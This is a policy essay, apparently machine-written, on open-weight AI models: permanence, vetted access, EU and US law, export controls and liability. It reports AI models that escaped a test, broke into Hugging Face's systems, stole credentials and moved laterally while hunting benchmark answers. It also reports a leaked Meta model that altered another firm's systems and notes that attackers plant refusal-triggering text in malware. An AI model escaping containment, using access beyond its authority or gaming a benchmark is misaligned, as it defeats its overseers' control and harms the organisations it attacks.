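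## What is gained when nobody can withdraw a model?

Before Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, Vercel could test the model only as long as Z.ai allowed it. After the release, Vercel could download the weights and keep the model even if Z.ai or a government tried to withdraw it. Many supporters of open weights see this permanence as a benefit in itself.

A company that sells access to a closed model can promise its customers privacy and continued service, but Ben Brooks calls such promises "parchment guarantees" in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025). He argues that a customer running an open-weight model on its own machines has a technical guarantee instead, because the developer has no way to interfere.

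*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) points out that holding the weights also protects users from unexpected updates. A downloaded model changes only when its holder changes it, whereas ChatGPT's users got OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o whether they wanted it or not.

The same permanence preserves a model's faults. Suppose a medical model recommends the wrong dose. A developer that keeps the weights private can correct it for every hospital in a day. If the weights are public, hospitals can refuse a bad update, but they can also neglect to install this fix. If a quarter of the hospitals still using the faulty version install it each month, about 18% will still be using that version after six months.

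### Demand for open models after June 2026

In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, giving businesses a new reason to worry about losing access. Z.ai, which released GLM-5.2 at about the same time, said frontier AI should not be "subject to withdrawal by a handful of rules at any moment". Its shares rose more than 30% on the next trading day, according to Gordon (2026) in *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, though investors were also reacting to the new model.

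Oren Michels, who runs the start-up Barndoor AI, said a product becomes much less reliable if everything in it depends on one frontier model. Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Crackdown on Top AI Fuels Open-Source Surge*, which quotes him, also reports that the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, fell from 55% to 33% between January and June. But the order came on 12 June, so most of this fall probably had other causes. Chinese models took all five top places on OpenRouter in July, according to Minevich (2026) in *The AI 'death zone' is here*, but they had already held the top four in the week of the order.

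Better figures come from Ramp, which tracks what its business customers spend on AI. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) reports that 6.1% of the businesses that buy AI paid for platforms serving open models in July, up from 4.5% in January. The closed developers' shares of businesses also rose in July, Anthropic's by 1.1 percentage points to 43.5% and OpenAI's slightly to 39.7%. Fable 5 made up only 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic, which may help explain why so few of them left because of its suspension.

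Price was probably a bigger attraction than permanence. DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $3.48 per million output tokens in June, compared with $50 for Fable 5. Thomson Reuters moved some document-review work from Claude to a model it had built on Alibaba's Qwen, and its technology chief said companies do not need ever larger and more expensive models. Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, built a model on Kimi K3 and said the new model beat Fable 5 on complex legal tasks.

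OpenRouter's and Ramp's figures do not include companies that download weights and run them on their own machines, which are the companies best protected against a withdrawal. A customer of a hosting platform can still lose its account, but it can then use the same model through another host, which a customer of Fable 5 could not do in June.

A company can also protect itself quite cheaply by saving a copy of a model and running it only when needed. If a company lost $20,000 for every day without its usual model, a 19-day suspension like Fable 5's would cost it $380,000. Keeping GLM-5.3 ready all year on sixteen processors rented at $3 an hour each would cost more, about $420,000. Saving the files on a drive and renting the processors for only those 19 days would cost about $22,000. The company would need to have tested the model beforehand, and to find sixteen processors when many other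 customers might also be looking for them.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, an AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's systems with no human directing it. It used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's machines, then collected credentials and moved into several internal computer clusters. Hugging Face had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions to find out what the agent had done.

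The company first gave the work to closed models through their commercial services. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands, because the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. None of the attack data, or the credentials mentioned in it, left the company.

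*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports, from Hugging Face's later account, that the closed models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The attackers turned out to be OpenAI models that had escaped from a test and were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the ExploitGym benchmark.

"Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission," said Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). His business depends on open models, so he has an interest in this conclusion. The company is more restrained in its written account, where it describes the episode as "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advises defenders to choose and vet in advance a capable model that they can run themselves.

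Hugging Face benefited mainly because GLM-5.2 ran on the company's own servers and didn't refuse the work. The model's permanence mattered less that week, since nobody was trying to withdraw it. Permanence matters more for the company's advice, because a defender who prepares a model in March needs to be sure of still having it in July. Security leaders from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Sophos had protested in June that the restrictions on Anthropic's models hurt defenders more than attackers, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026).

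The incident also supports the case for being able to withdraw a model, since OpenAI could deactivate the unreleased prototype involved in the attack.

### Attackers keep their copies too

Nobody can withdraw GLM-5.2 from an attacker who has saved a copy, just as nobody can withdraw it from Hugging Face. In August, researchers at the security company Dream found that somebody had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, Axios reported. The defenders' argument therefore depends on whether permanent access to the same model helps them more than it helps attackers.

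Delangue argues that attackers already ignore guardrails and that defenders need the same abilities. The argument is persuasive for hacking, where a defender can use a model to find a flaw and then fix it. Even there, an attacker may need only one flaw that the defender missed.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, doubts that broad access necessarily favours defenders, and he is most worried about biology. In a statement Anthropic published in July, he warned that a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case. A defender with a copy of the same model would still have to run trials, build factories and vaccinate people.

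Amodei sells closed models but does not want a ban on open ones. He calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and agrees that they give customers more control. He objects to those dangerous enough for their permanence to matter, and he wants developers to test whether a model is that dangerous before releasing it. The GLM-5.2 case can't settle that question, because one successful investigation shows that a defender benefited but not how many attackers did.

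### Vetted access for defenders

Closed developers could help many defenders without publishing weights by relaxing safeguards for people whose identity and work they had checked. Anthropic already had a programme for this when the attack began. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) describes how, in April, Claude blocked Helton's question about settings in a programming tool and invited him to apply.

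The programme has since grown. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), updated in October, offers a "Defense Access" tier that covers incident response and malware analysis, the work Hugging Face needed to do. Companies and individuals can apply, including unpaid maintainers of open-source software, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. An approved security team could use a stronger model than GLM-5.2 without buying or renting processors.

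A company has to apply before it needs help, though. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 9 to 13 July, so a two-day wait would have taken up about half of it. Anthropic also warns that approved users may still meet some refusals, and it normally requires them to let it retain their data. Some organisations are exempt, and Anthropic plans to let others keep the data in cloud storage they control. Hugging Face avoided the data retention issue by keeping the logs on its own servers.

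Attackers can exploit any refusals that remain. *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary*, by the technology services company WWT, warns that some attackers now put text in their malware to make AI models refuse to analyse it. It still recommends applying to both Anthropic's and OpenAI's vetted-access programmes.

Anthropic can narrow or withdraw an approved user's access if it sees activity that violates its policies. This makes the programme safer than publishing weights, but it also means defenders cannot rely on it completely. In June, the partners who used Mythos 5 for defensive work lost it along with everyone else, despite having been vetted. Vetted access is therefore a good main tool for most defenders, and an open model is a useful backup for those who can run one.

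### The Open Secure AI Alliance

NVIDIA launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July, less than two weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* cites the investigation as proof that defenders need advanced models they can inspect, adapt and run themselves. The members commit to building and sharing open security tools, and to using them to fix and disclose software flaws. They also want policymakers to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities".

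Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral, Hugging Face and Thinking Machines joined NVIDIA's Open Security AI Alliance. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are not on NVIDIA's list of inaugural partners, and Muncaster (2026) noted the absences in *NVIDIA's Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names*. Z.ai is not on the list either, although the alliance's main example depends on Z.ai's model.

By 4 August the alliance had more than 120 members, according to NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*. Most of their contributions were software that surrounds a model, such as an NVIDIA program that restricts what an AI agent can see and do, and a Capital One program that looks for flaws in code. Members also contributed some weights, including those of a Mistral model that classifies unsafe content. SpaceXAI said at the launch that it planned to publish the weights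 of its Grok models.

Members also drafted guidelines called the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. Organisations would report AI security incidents and near misses in confidence. The exchange would inform those affected, look for recurring failures and publish advice. It would work equally well for incidents involving open and closed models.

NVIDIA accepts that people can misuse open models and calls for rigorous evaluation and rapid repair. But its launch text does not require members to run any test before publishing weights, or give a procedure for dealing with a model that proves dangerous afterwards. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that NVIDIA also has a commercial reason to promote open models, because every additional model creates demand for its chips.

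### Research and outside scrutiny

In November 2024, Mozilla and Columbia University brought more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists to San Francisco for the Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety. In their report on the meeting, François and colleagues argue that openness can make AI safer because outsiders can examine a model and fix problems without waiting for its developer. Openness also lets people from different cultures decide what a safe answer looks like in their own language.

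Some of this research is impossible through an ordinary chat window. One example is Gemma Scope, a set of tools from Google that breaks down Gemma 2's internal activity into simpler parts that people may be able to interpret. Outsiders can use the tools because Gemma 2's weights are public.

Other research needs less than the full weights. François and colleagues mention a standard measure of how well a model detects unsafe content, which requires the model's probability for each answer. They found that some closed services did not supply these probabilities. A company could start supplying them without releasing the weights.

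A developer could also let vetted researchers study the weights on its own machines, as Thinking Machines has proposed. That would be enough for many experiments, but the developer would choose the researchers and could end the work. It might turn away a team whose findings could embarrass it. If the developer later deleted the model, nobody could repeat the experiments to check the results. Public weights solve both problems because anyone can download a copy, study it without the developer's permission, and keep it.

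François and colleagues compare open models to open-source security tools. They cite the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which described a general consensus that such tools help defenders more than they help attackers, who can often get them anyway. The comparison suits a general-purpose model less well than a program that scans for known flaws, because the model may also be good at biology, where no such consensus exists. Openness also doesn't guarantee that anyone will do the safety work. The convening found few safety tests that cover several languages or combine text with images, and only limited defences for AI agents.

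### Dependence on a few firms

Brooks calls dependence on a few closed providers "digital feudalism". He imagines an economy in which small businesses and public agencies have to automate but must "rent their digital plows from a handful of companies". In Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), more than 200 companies and organisations similarly warned that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They also acknowledged that developers cannot control weights once they are released.

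Brooks accepts that a dangerous open model may be impossible to withdraw. He argues that governments should still permit powerful open models unless they have good evidence of an unacceptable risk that cheaper measures cannot reduce. He adds that society can also stop harm elsewhere, for example when banks block fraudulent payments or laboratories screen orders for dangerous materials.

Brooks's assessment of the evidence is out of date. He wrote in August 2025 that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages, but open models can now build working attacks on software. His rule may still be right, though it might now justify restricting some models it would have permitted then.

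Open weights also give less independence than the word "feudalism" suggests. A business can keep GLM-5.3 forever, but it still depends on Z.ai or a rival for a better model. Brooks concedes that only a few well-funded companies may be able to afford frontier models, and that they may share them only for a time. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Asharq Al-Awsat that China, too, would not want models as capable as Mythos to be open if it considered them risky. Moonshot has since published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the UK's AISI found comparable to Mythos 5 in simulated network attacks, but Moonshot has no obligation to publish its next model.

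Hugging Face is the main site for downloading open weights, and Nolan noted reports in August that NVIDIA, the main chip supplier, had agreed to buy it for $12.9 billion. A new owner could change the site's rules but could not withdraw the copies people had already saved.

### Which benefits need public weights?

Many users need only assured access, a strong guarantee that they can keep using a model. A developer could offer a long-term contract, or license a private copy that the customer runs on its own machines. It could also use escrow, in which a neutral company holds the weights and hands them to the customer if the developer goes bankrupt or breaks its contract. Software suppliers already use escrow for their source code. The table compares these options with what users gain from public weights.

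| Benefit | Option without public weights | What the user would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Service continues if the developer loses interest | Long-term contract or escrow | Protection if the contract has broad exceptions |
| Confidential records stay in-house | Licensed private copy | The low price of a free download |
| Investigators can analyse attacks | Vetted access, approved in advance | Certainty that the model will not refuse |
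| Researchers can study a model's internal activity | Supervised access to the weights | Freedom from the developer's choice of researchers |
| Others can repeat old experiments | An independent archive of retired models | Access for anyone the archive turns away |
| A foreign government cannot cut off the model | Private copy already in the user's country | Future versions |
| Anyone can examine or adapt the model without permission | None | The whole benefit |

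Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, says open models are important for professional uses such as sensitive data analysis, regulated work and authorised security testing. A private copy would serve most of these uses, and the developer would know who held one. If the developer later found a serious danger, it could contact every customer and enforce its contracts. Z.ai cannot do that with the unknown number of people who downloaded GLM-5.3. But a private copy can still leak, and a small start-up may not be able to afford one.

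A more basic problem with contracts is that guaranteeing access to a model conflicts with keeping the power to withdraw it in an emergency. A developer that promises to provide a model for five years whatever happens gives up much of that power. If the contract makes an exception for safety, the customer can lose the model at short notice, as Fable 5's customers did. The two sides can narrow the exception, for instance by letting an independent panel decide, but they cannot remove the conflict.

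No contract with Anthropic would have prevented the June shutdown, because the company had to obey the government. An escrow company could receive the same kind of order. A French bank with a model already on its own servers could have kept using it without breaking French law, whether the weights were public or licensed privately. An American bank would gain less from a copy, because its own government could order it to stop using the model, and it would probably comply.

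Public weights are hardest to replace for people who couldn't get any developer's approval or don't want to ask for it. These people include a researcher investigating the developer, a volunteer adapting a model to a language with few speakers, and a journalist whose government controls the local AI companies. If a developer gives them access without requiring approval, criminals get it too.

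## What do laws ask of a developer who cannot recall a model?

Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can tell a developer to recall a general-purpose model, one that can do many kinds of task, even if its weights are already public. According to the Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission may, where "necessary and appropriate", request that a developer meet its duties under the Act, reduce a serious risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The Commission has had these enforcement powers since 2 August 2026.

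The Commission can talk to the developer before it requests anything. If the developer of a high-risk model offers adequate measures, the Commission can make them binding and close the case. This may be the most useful part of the article for open-weight models, because the developer can offer measures it is able to carry out, such as warning known users or holding back its next model.

### What a recall order could reach

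The Act defines recall only for an "AI system", the finished product that someone builds around a model, and not for the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 3* page describes recall as any measure "aiming to achieve" the return of a system that has reached "deployers", or to take it out of service or disable it.

If a court applied that definition to models, an open-weight developer might be able to comply. The words "aiming to achieve" seem to require a serious attempt, and a developer that asked every host and known customer to stop could claim to have made one, however many copies survived. The term "deployers" also excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so the recall would not cover an enthusiast's copy at home.

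If the Commission ordered Z.ai to recall GLM-5.3, Z.ai would have a strong reason to delete its page and send out requests, at least if it had business in Europe to lose. But the order would bind only Z.ai. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, people who fine-tune a model take on a developer's duties only if they use more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Almost nobody who makes a derivative will come near that limit. For a model like gpt-oss-120b, which cost about $6 million to train, reaching it would cost about $2 million, while restoring dangerous knowledge can cost as little as $100.

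National authorities in the EU have separate powers over AI systems that present a risk, and they could order a bank or hospital to stop using a product built on GLM-5.3. Together, the two kinds of order would probably end the model's use in most law-abiding European businesses, but they would not affect copies that criminals had saved.

### Exemptions for open models, and where they end

Most open-weight developers face lighter duties than this. The European Commission exempts them from keeping technical documents for regulators, supplying documents to companies that build on the model, and appointing a representative in the EU. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. To qualify, a developer has to publish the weights and information about the model's design and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and share the model without payment.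 GLM-5.3 might not qualify, since its licence makes some large companies pass a review first.

The exemptions do not cover models that pose "systemic risk", meaning those that are among the most capable and could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses this risk. The developer of such a model has two weeks to notify the Commission, and must test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

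A threshold based on training compute can miss models that need safety testing. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips, each of which can do at most about 10^15 operations a second at the precision developers commonly use. Even if every chip had run at full speed, the total would be about 7.6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. Yet OpenAI thought the model capable enough to need worst-case fine-tuning. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, but if it does so after the weights are public, the duty to test comes too late to affect the release.

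The threshold can also cover too many companies. The experts who led the drafting of the detailed rules assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they warned that the 10^25 figure might soon stop matching that group.

The detailed rules are in the Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to models with systemic risk. Before release, a signatory must decide whether the model's risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model, as necessary. Its safeguards should withstand attacks, including fine-tuning, in a way that suits how it plans to release the model. The Code suggests, among other measures, keeping the weights off the internet at first and widening access gradually.

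The Code also sensibly exempts a developer from protecting a model against theft once its weights are public. It extends this exemption to any model less capable than one that people can already download, so each strong open release lowers the security that the Code requires of other companies, including those with closed models.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel note in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that the Code acknowledges that open models are hard to monitor after release, and so emphasises earlier safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to the people who build on the model. That emphasis seems right, but it means that European law affects an open model most before anyone outside the company has used it. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance, and by then most users of those models will have moved to others.

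### California's shutdown duty

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, but it did not become law. Before training a covered model, developers would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown". The bill would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train.

Open-weight developers objected that they could not shut down other people's copies. Lawmakers responded by limiting the shutdown duty in the final bill to models and derivatives the developer controlled. A company that had published its weights could therefore have complied by turning off its own servers. The shutdown clause in the voluntary Paris Call calls for about the same.

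Another clause would have mattered more for open weights, because it applied before the upload and would have achieved most of what people expected from the shutdown duty. It would have banned the release of a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model, or a derivative of it, would cause or help cause mass casualties or comparable damage. A developer would have stayed responsible for derivatives unless someone had spent more than $10 million, and a great deal of computing, on the changes. Meta, for example, could not have avoided responsibility by arguing that a stranger had removed a model's refusals for $100.

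Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and might give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models could be just as dangerous.

### The state laws that followed

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, imposes no shutdown duty. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model when they release it, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires published frameworks, but gives developers only 72 hours to report incidents. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028.

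None of these duties depends on being able to recall a model, so an open-weight developer can fulfil them all. But it can report only the incidents it hears about, and it cannot monitor private copies. An annual audit might also come months after the weights are released. It could show that the company had not followed its own framework, which would matter for the next model.

SB 53 settles one argument about marginal risk. When a developer considers whether its model could contribute to a catastrophe by supplying information, it may leave out information that people can find in much the same form elsewhere, such as in a library, but only if the other source is not itself an AI model of this kind. A developer in California therefore cannot leave out information on the grounds that Kimi already supplies it.

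California and New York place their heaviest duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. That threshold is sensible for closed models, because a company with little revenue usually has few customers, which limits the harm it can do. It suits open-weight models badly, because a start-up with $20 million in revenue can publish a model that millions of people download, most of whom pay it nothing.

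### The federal exemption

In June 2026, President Trump ordered a voluntary framework for checking the hacking abilities of advanced models. The White House discussed the details with technology companies in early August. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the framework would not apply to open-weight models, citing three people who knew the policy. The exemption included Chinese open models.

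MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, gave the fullest criticism of the exemption in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026). He traced it to a campaign by Nvidia and a new lobby group, the Little Tech Association. They had been fighting proposals to restrict Chinese open models, and in his view they won more than they needed. He thinks banning open models would be a terrible idea, but sees no reason to exempt them from a safety review.

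His best example is Meta. Its closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet through a tester's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. Under the exemption, the government would have had reason to review Muse Spark 1.1, which Meta could still switch off, but not Muse Spark 1.2, which Meta could not recall once its weights were published.

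MacCarthy also addresses the objection that reviewing an open model is pointless because users can remove its safeguards. He replies that people can defeat a closed model's safeguards too, for instance by training another model on its answers. This is his weakest argument, since the developer of a closed model can ban people who do this. A better reply is that reviewers can use worst-case fine-tuning, which doesn't assume that the safeguards will last.

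Supporters of lighter rules for open models had made their case before the exemption became known. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argued in July that a healthy mix of open and closed models helps defensive tools spread, and that policymakers should focus on the firms that provide access to models. Another reason for the exemption, according to Dahlkamp and colleagues, was that the administration did not want the United States to lose its technological lead over China because of heavy regulation. They also noted that open models did not yet match the best American ones.

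That last point was fair in August, but Kimi K3.1 Pro weakened it in November. If a gap in ability justified the exemption, that justification is mostly gone, at least for hacking.

In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration had still not published the policy framework and that it was still unclear which models the framework covers. A start-up that wants to know whether it should submit a model before uploading it can rely only on press reports.

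Congress may replace the arrangement, though none of the three proposals that Transformer reported on in early December is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. That requirement would work as well for open weights as for closed ones if the bill counts an upload as a release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Its effect on open models would depend largely on whether the original developer is still liable after someone else fine-tunes the model.

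### Export controls and chokepoints

Export law has already forced one withdrawal, when Anthropic shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. Lawyers still disagree about whether answering a foreigner's prompt counts as an export, as the Harvard Law Review blog explained.

Publishing a model's weights has tended to end the government's control over them. In January 2025, the Biden administration created the first export controls on model weights, which covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* confirmed that open-weight models were exempt. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, explains that they were exempt because export rules don't restrict "published" technology, which is technology available to the public with no limits on sharing it further.

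Under the rule, a company could have needed a licence to send its strongest weights to one hospital in Brazil, but not to release the same weights to everybody. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in 2025, though *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) notes that the underlying legal powers survived. A future rule could therefore require a licence before a developer uploads a dangerous model, but requiring one after the upload would achieve little.

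After publication, the remaining option is Khawam's approach of applying export controls at chokepoints, the places that many users have to pass through. Several possible chokepoints follow from what it takes to run a large model.

- **Computing power.** Few people own the processors that a model like GLM-5.3 needs. The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and it could ask more of companies that rent them out.
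- **Hosts.** The reported order on liability for hosting Chinese models would act at this point.
- **The developer's own supplies.** The government can put a company on the Entity List, which restricts what others may sell to it. According to Lawfare, it was reportedly considering this for Moonshot, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table".

The Entity List is the weakest of these against a model that already exists. Z.ai was on the list when it published GLM-5.3, but Americans could still download the model because the list restricts only exports to listed companies. Listing a company might slow down its next model.

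Controls on computing are more promising for very large models, but less so each year as hardware improves. According to an August article in Just Security, export controls can delay rivals and make their progress harder, but cannot determine who leads in AI when people around the world publish and adapt models. A delay may be enough for the purpose of withdrawing a model. If controls on hosts and chips kept most attackers from using a new model for six months, defenders could fix many of the flaws that attackers would use it to find.

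These controls also have drawbacks. A second Just Security article warns that licensing open models would force developers to check who their users are, which would defeat the purpose of open access and do little to prevent domestic misuse. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a paper with almost the same title as the LessWrong essay, adds that export control works reasonably well for goods officials can see and trace, and that closing off open models by itself moves the danger to places that are harder to govern.

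### Removing Chinese models from American companies

A government that cannot recall a model can still tell lawful users to stop using it. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published an investigation into Chinese open models, after questioning Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. Their report compares the models with telephone equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Congress heard warnings about that equipment in 2012, but rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to "rip and replace" it.

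According to Smalley's summary of the warning in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026), removing the models once they are established would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. The report's foreword is slightly more cautious. It applies "years" and "billions" to the general pattern set by Huawei and ZTE, and says that replacing an AI model's derivatives "can take months of work". It focuses mainly on the difficulty of finding them, since a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product, and buyers may never learn where the model came from.

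A company that knows which models it is running could plausibly replace one in months. A business that reaches a model through a standard interface might switch in a week, but one that has fine-tuned a model on its own records has to repeat the training and testing. Replacing a model across the whole economy could plausibly take years, because somebody has to find where it is being used first.

One of the report's twelve recommendations is an AI bill of materials, a list of the models inside a product. This would help with withdrawing any model, including an American one with a dangerous fault. The chairs would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive jobs in critical infrastructure, and they want the United States to build open models.

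The report also describes a case in which somebody broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool developed in China that ran on a DeepSeek model. A ban on using DeepSeek in banks would not have prevented this, because it would not have stopped the attacker from using the model.

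### China's position

China regulates AI services and has a policy of encouraging open models. Its 2023 Interim Measures apply to both open and closed models, but Özcan and colleagues found that they deal mainly with content, intellectual property and users' rights, and pay less attention to dangerous abilities. The measures cover services offered to the public in China, so they give officials power over Chinese hosts but little over copies in other countries.

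The State Council, China's cabinet, has directed the building of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", according to a report by the House Homeland Security Committee, whose chairs see this as a plan to make other countries dependent. According to the same report, Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models, and some newer Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

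If China limited open release, the restriction could cover the successor to Kimi K3.1 Pro but not the copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro that people already have. MacCarthy hopes the United States and China can cooperate on dangerous models, as they already do against online scams and child abuse imagery. He argues the United States would have more to bargain with if it required all models to undergo safety reviews before entering its market.

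### Three ways to write the law

Legislators could require approval before release, place duties on hosts, or make developers pay for harm afterwards. The table compares what each would do about an open-weight model.

| Design | What it can prevent | What it misses | Cost to a small developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | Any copies getting out | Dangers the tests don't find, and models from other countries | Testing and delay, which could be heavy |
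| Duties on hosts | Casual use, and use of models too big for most people's machines | Private copies and foreign hosts | Low, unless it runs its own hosting service |
| Liability afterwards | Careless releases by companies with money to lose | Developers who are poor, abroad or hard to link to the harm | Low until something goes wrong, then possibly ruinous |

Liability is attractive because no official has to predict which models are dangerous. A developer that expects to pay for harm has a reason to test carefully, and it usually knows its model best. But the incentive is limited by what the developer can pay. Suppose a release has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of damage, an expected harm of $100 million. A start-up worth $200 million can lose no more than that, so its expected liability is only $2 million, and it has no financial reason to spend more than $2 million on precautions.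 If victims could trace the harm to the model only one time in four, its expected liability would fall to $500,000.

Liability is hard to prove when a model's weights are open. A South Korean bank that wanted compensation would have to show which model the attacker used, and then whether the fault lay with DeepSeek, the maker of the hacking tool, or someone who had modified either one. The attacker may have left no record of using the model, since nobody was monitoring that copy.

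The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product whose maker can owe compensation without being at fault. It will apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026; GLM-5.3, Muse Spark Open and Kimi K3.1 Pro all came out before then. *The Open-Weight Paradox* recommends building on the directive's approach so that commercial distributors of open weights bear a proportionate share of responsibility for foreseeable harm.

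The directive compensates only individuals, so it would not help a bank. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, which protects volunteers. A maker can also escape liability for a fault that probably arose after its product went on sale, unless the fault was still within the maker's control, for instance because it failed to supply a safety update. Open-weight developers mostly give up that control, while developers of closed models keep it. The law may therefore hold an open-weight developer less responsible for later faults because it gave up the power to correct them.

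If a regulator could order Hugging Face and the cloud companies to stop supplying a model, the developer would not have to rely on them to honor voluntary requests. MacCarthy argues that most people would find a banned model hard to get, because they need a site to download it from or a server to run it on, and American law can reach both. He compares this to gun bans, which improve public safety even though criminals sometimes evade them. The comparison works better for models that need a rack of processors than for those that run on a laptop, and better for harms that grow with the number of users than for those that a single capable attacker can cause.

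Approval before release fits best because it applies while the developer can still do everything the law might ask. Recall orders, takedowns and lawsuits all begin after copies have spread. But approval depends on the quality of the tests, so the other two designs, duties on hosts and liability, are still worth having as support. Duties on hosts can limit the damage from a mistake, and liability gives companies a reason not to hide bad results from the regulator.

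In the United States, such a law might also have to survive a First Amendment challenge, since courts are deeply suspicious of rules that require permission to publish. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but thinks any licensing scheme should include free-speech protections in case they are. These would probably include narrow criteria, a short deadline for the regulator and quick access to a judge. A short deadline would also suit small developers, but would leave less time for tests.

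The cost of approval falls unevenly. If a full evaluation costs $1 million, it adds about 17% to the cost of a model trained for $6 million, and 0.3% to the cost of one trained for $300 million. A six-week wait may also hurt a start-up more, because it has fewer other products bringing in revenue. Exempting companies with low revenue would solve this, but it would also let through the releases that worry people, for the same reasons that the $500 million limit is a poor fit.

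A better exemption would depend on the model. Every developer could run a short set of standard tests, and those whose models were clearly weaker than the best open models in each dangerous subject, and no cheaper to run, could release them immediately. For a university with a small language model, the tests would take an afternoon. A start-up with a model near the top would have to wait for the full evaluation, but the government could pay for it, since the UK's AISI and the American CAISI already test open models at public expense. The start-up would still bear the cost of the delay, though a hosted service could reduce that cost.
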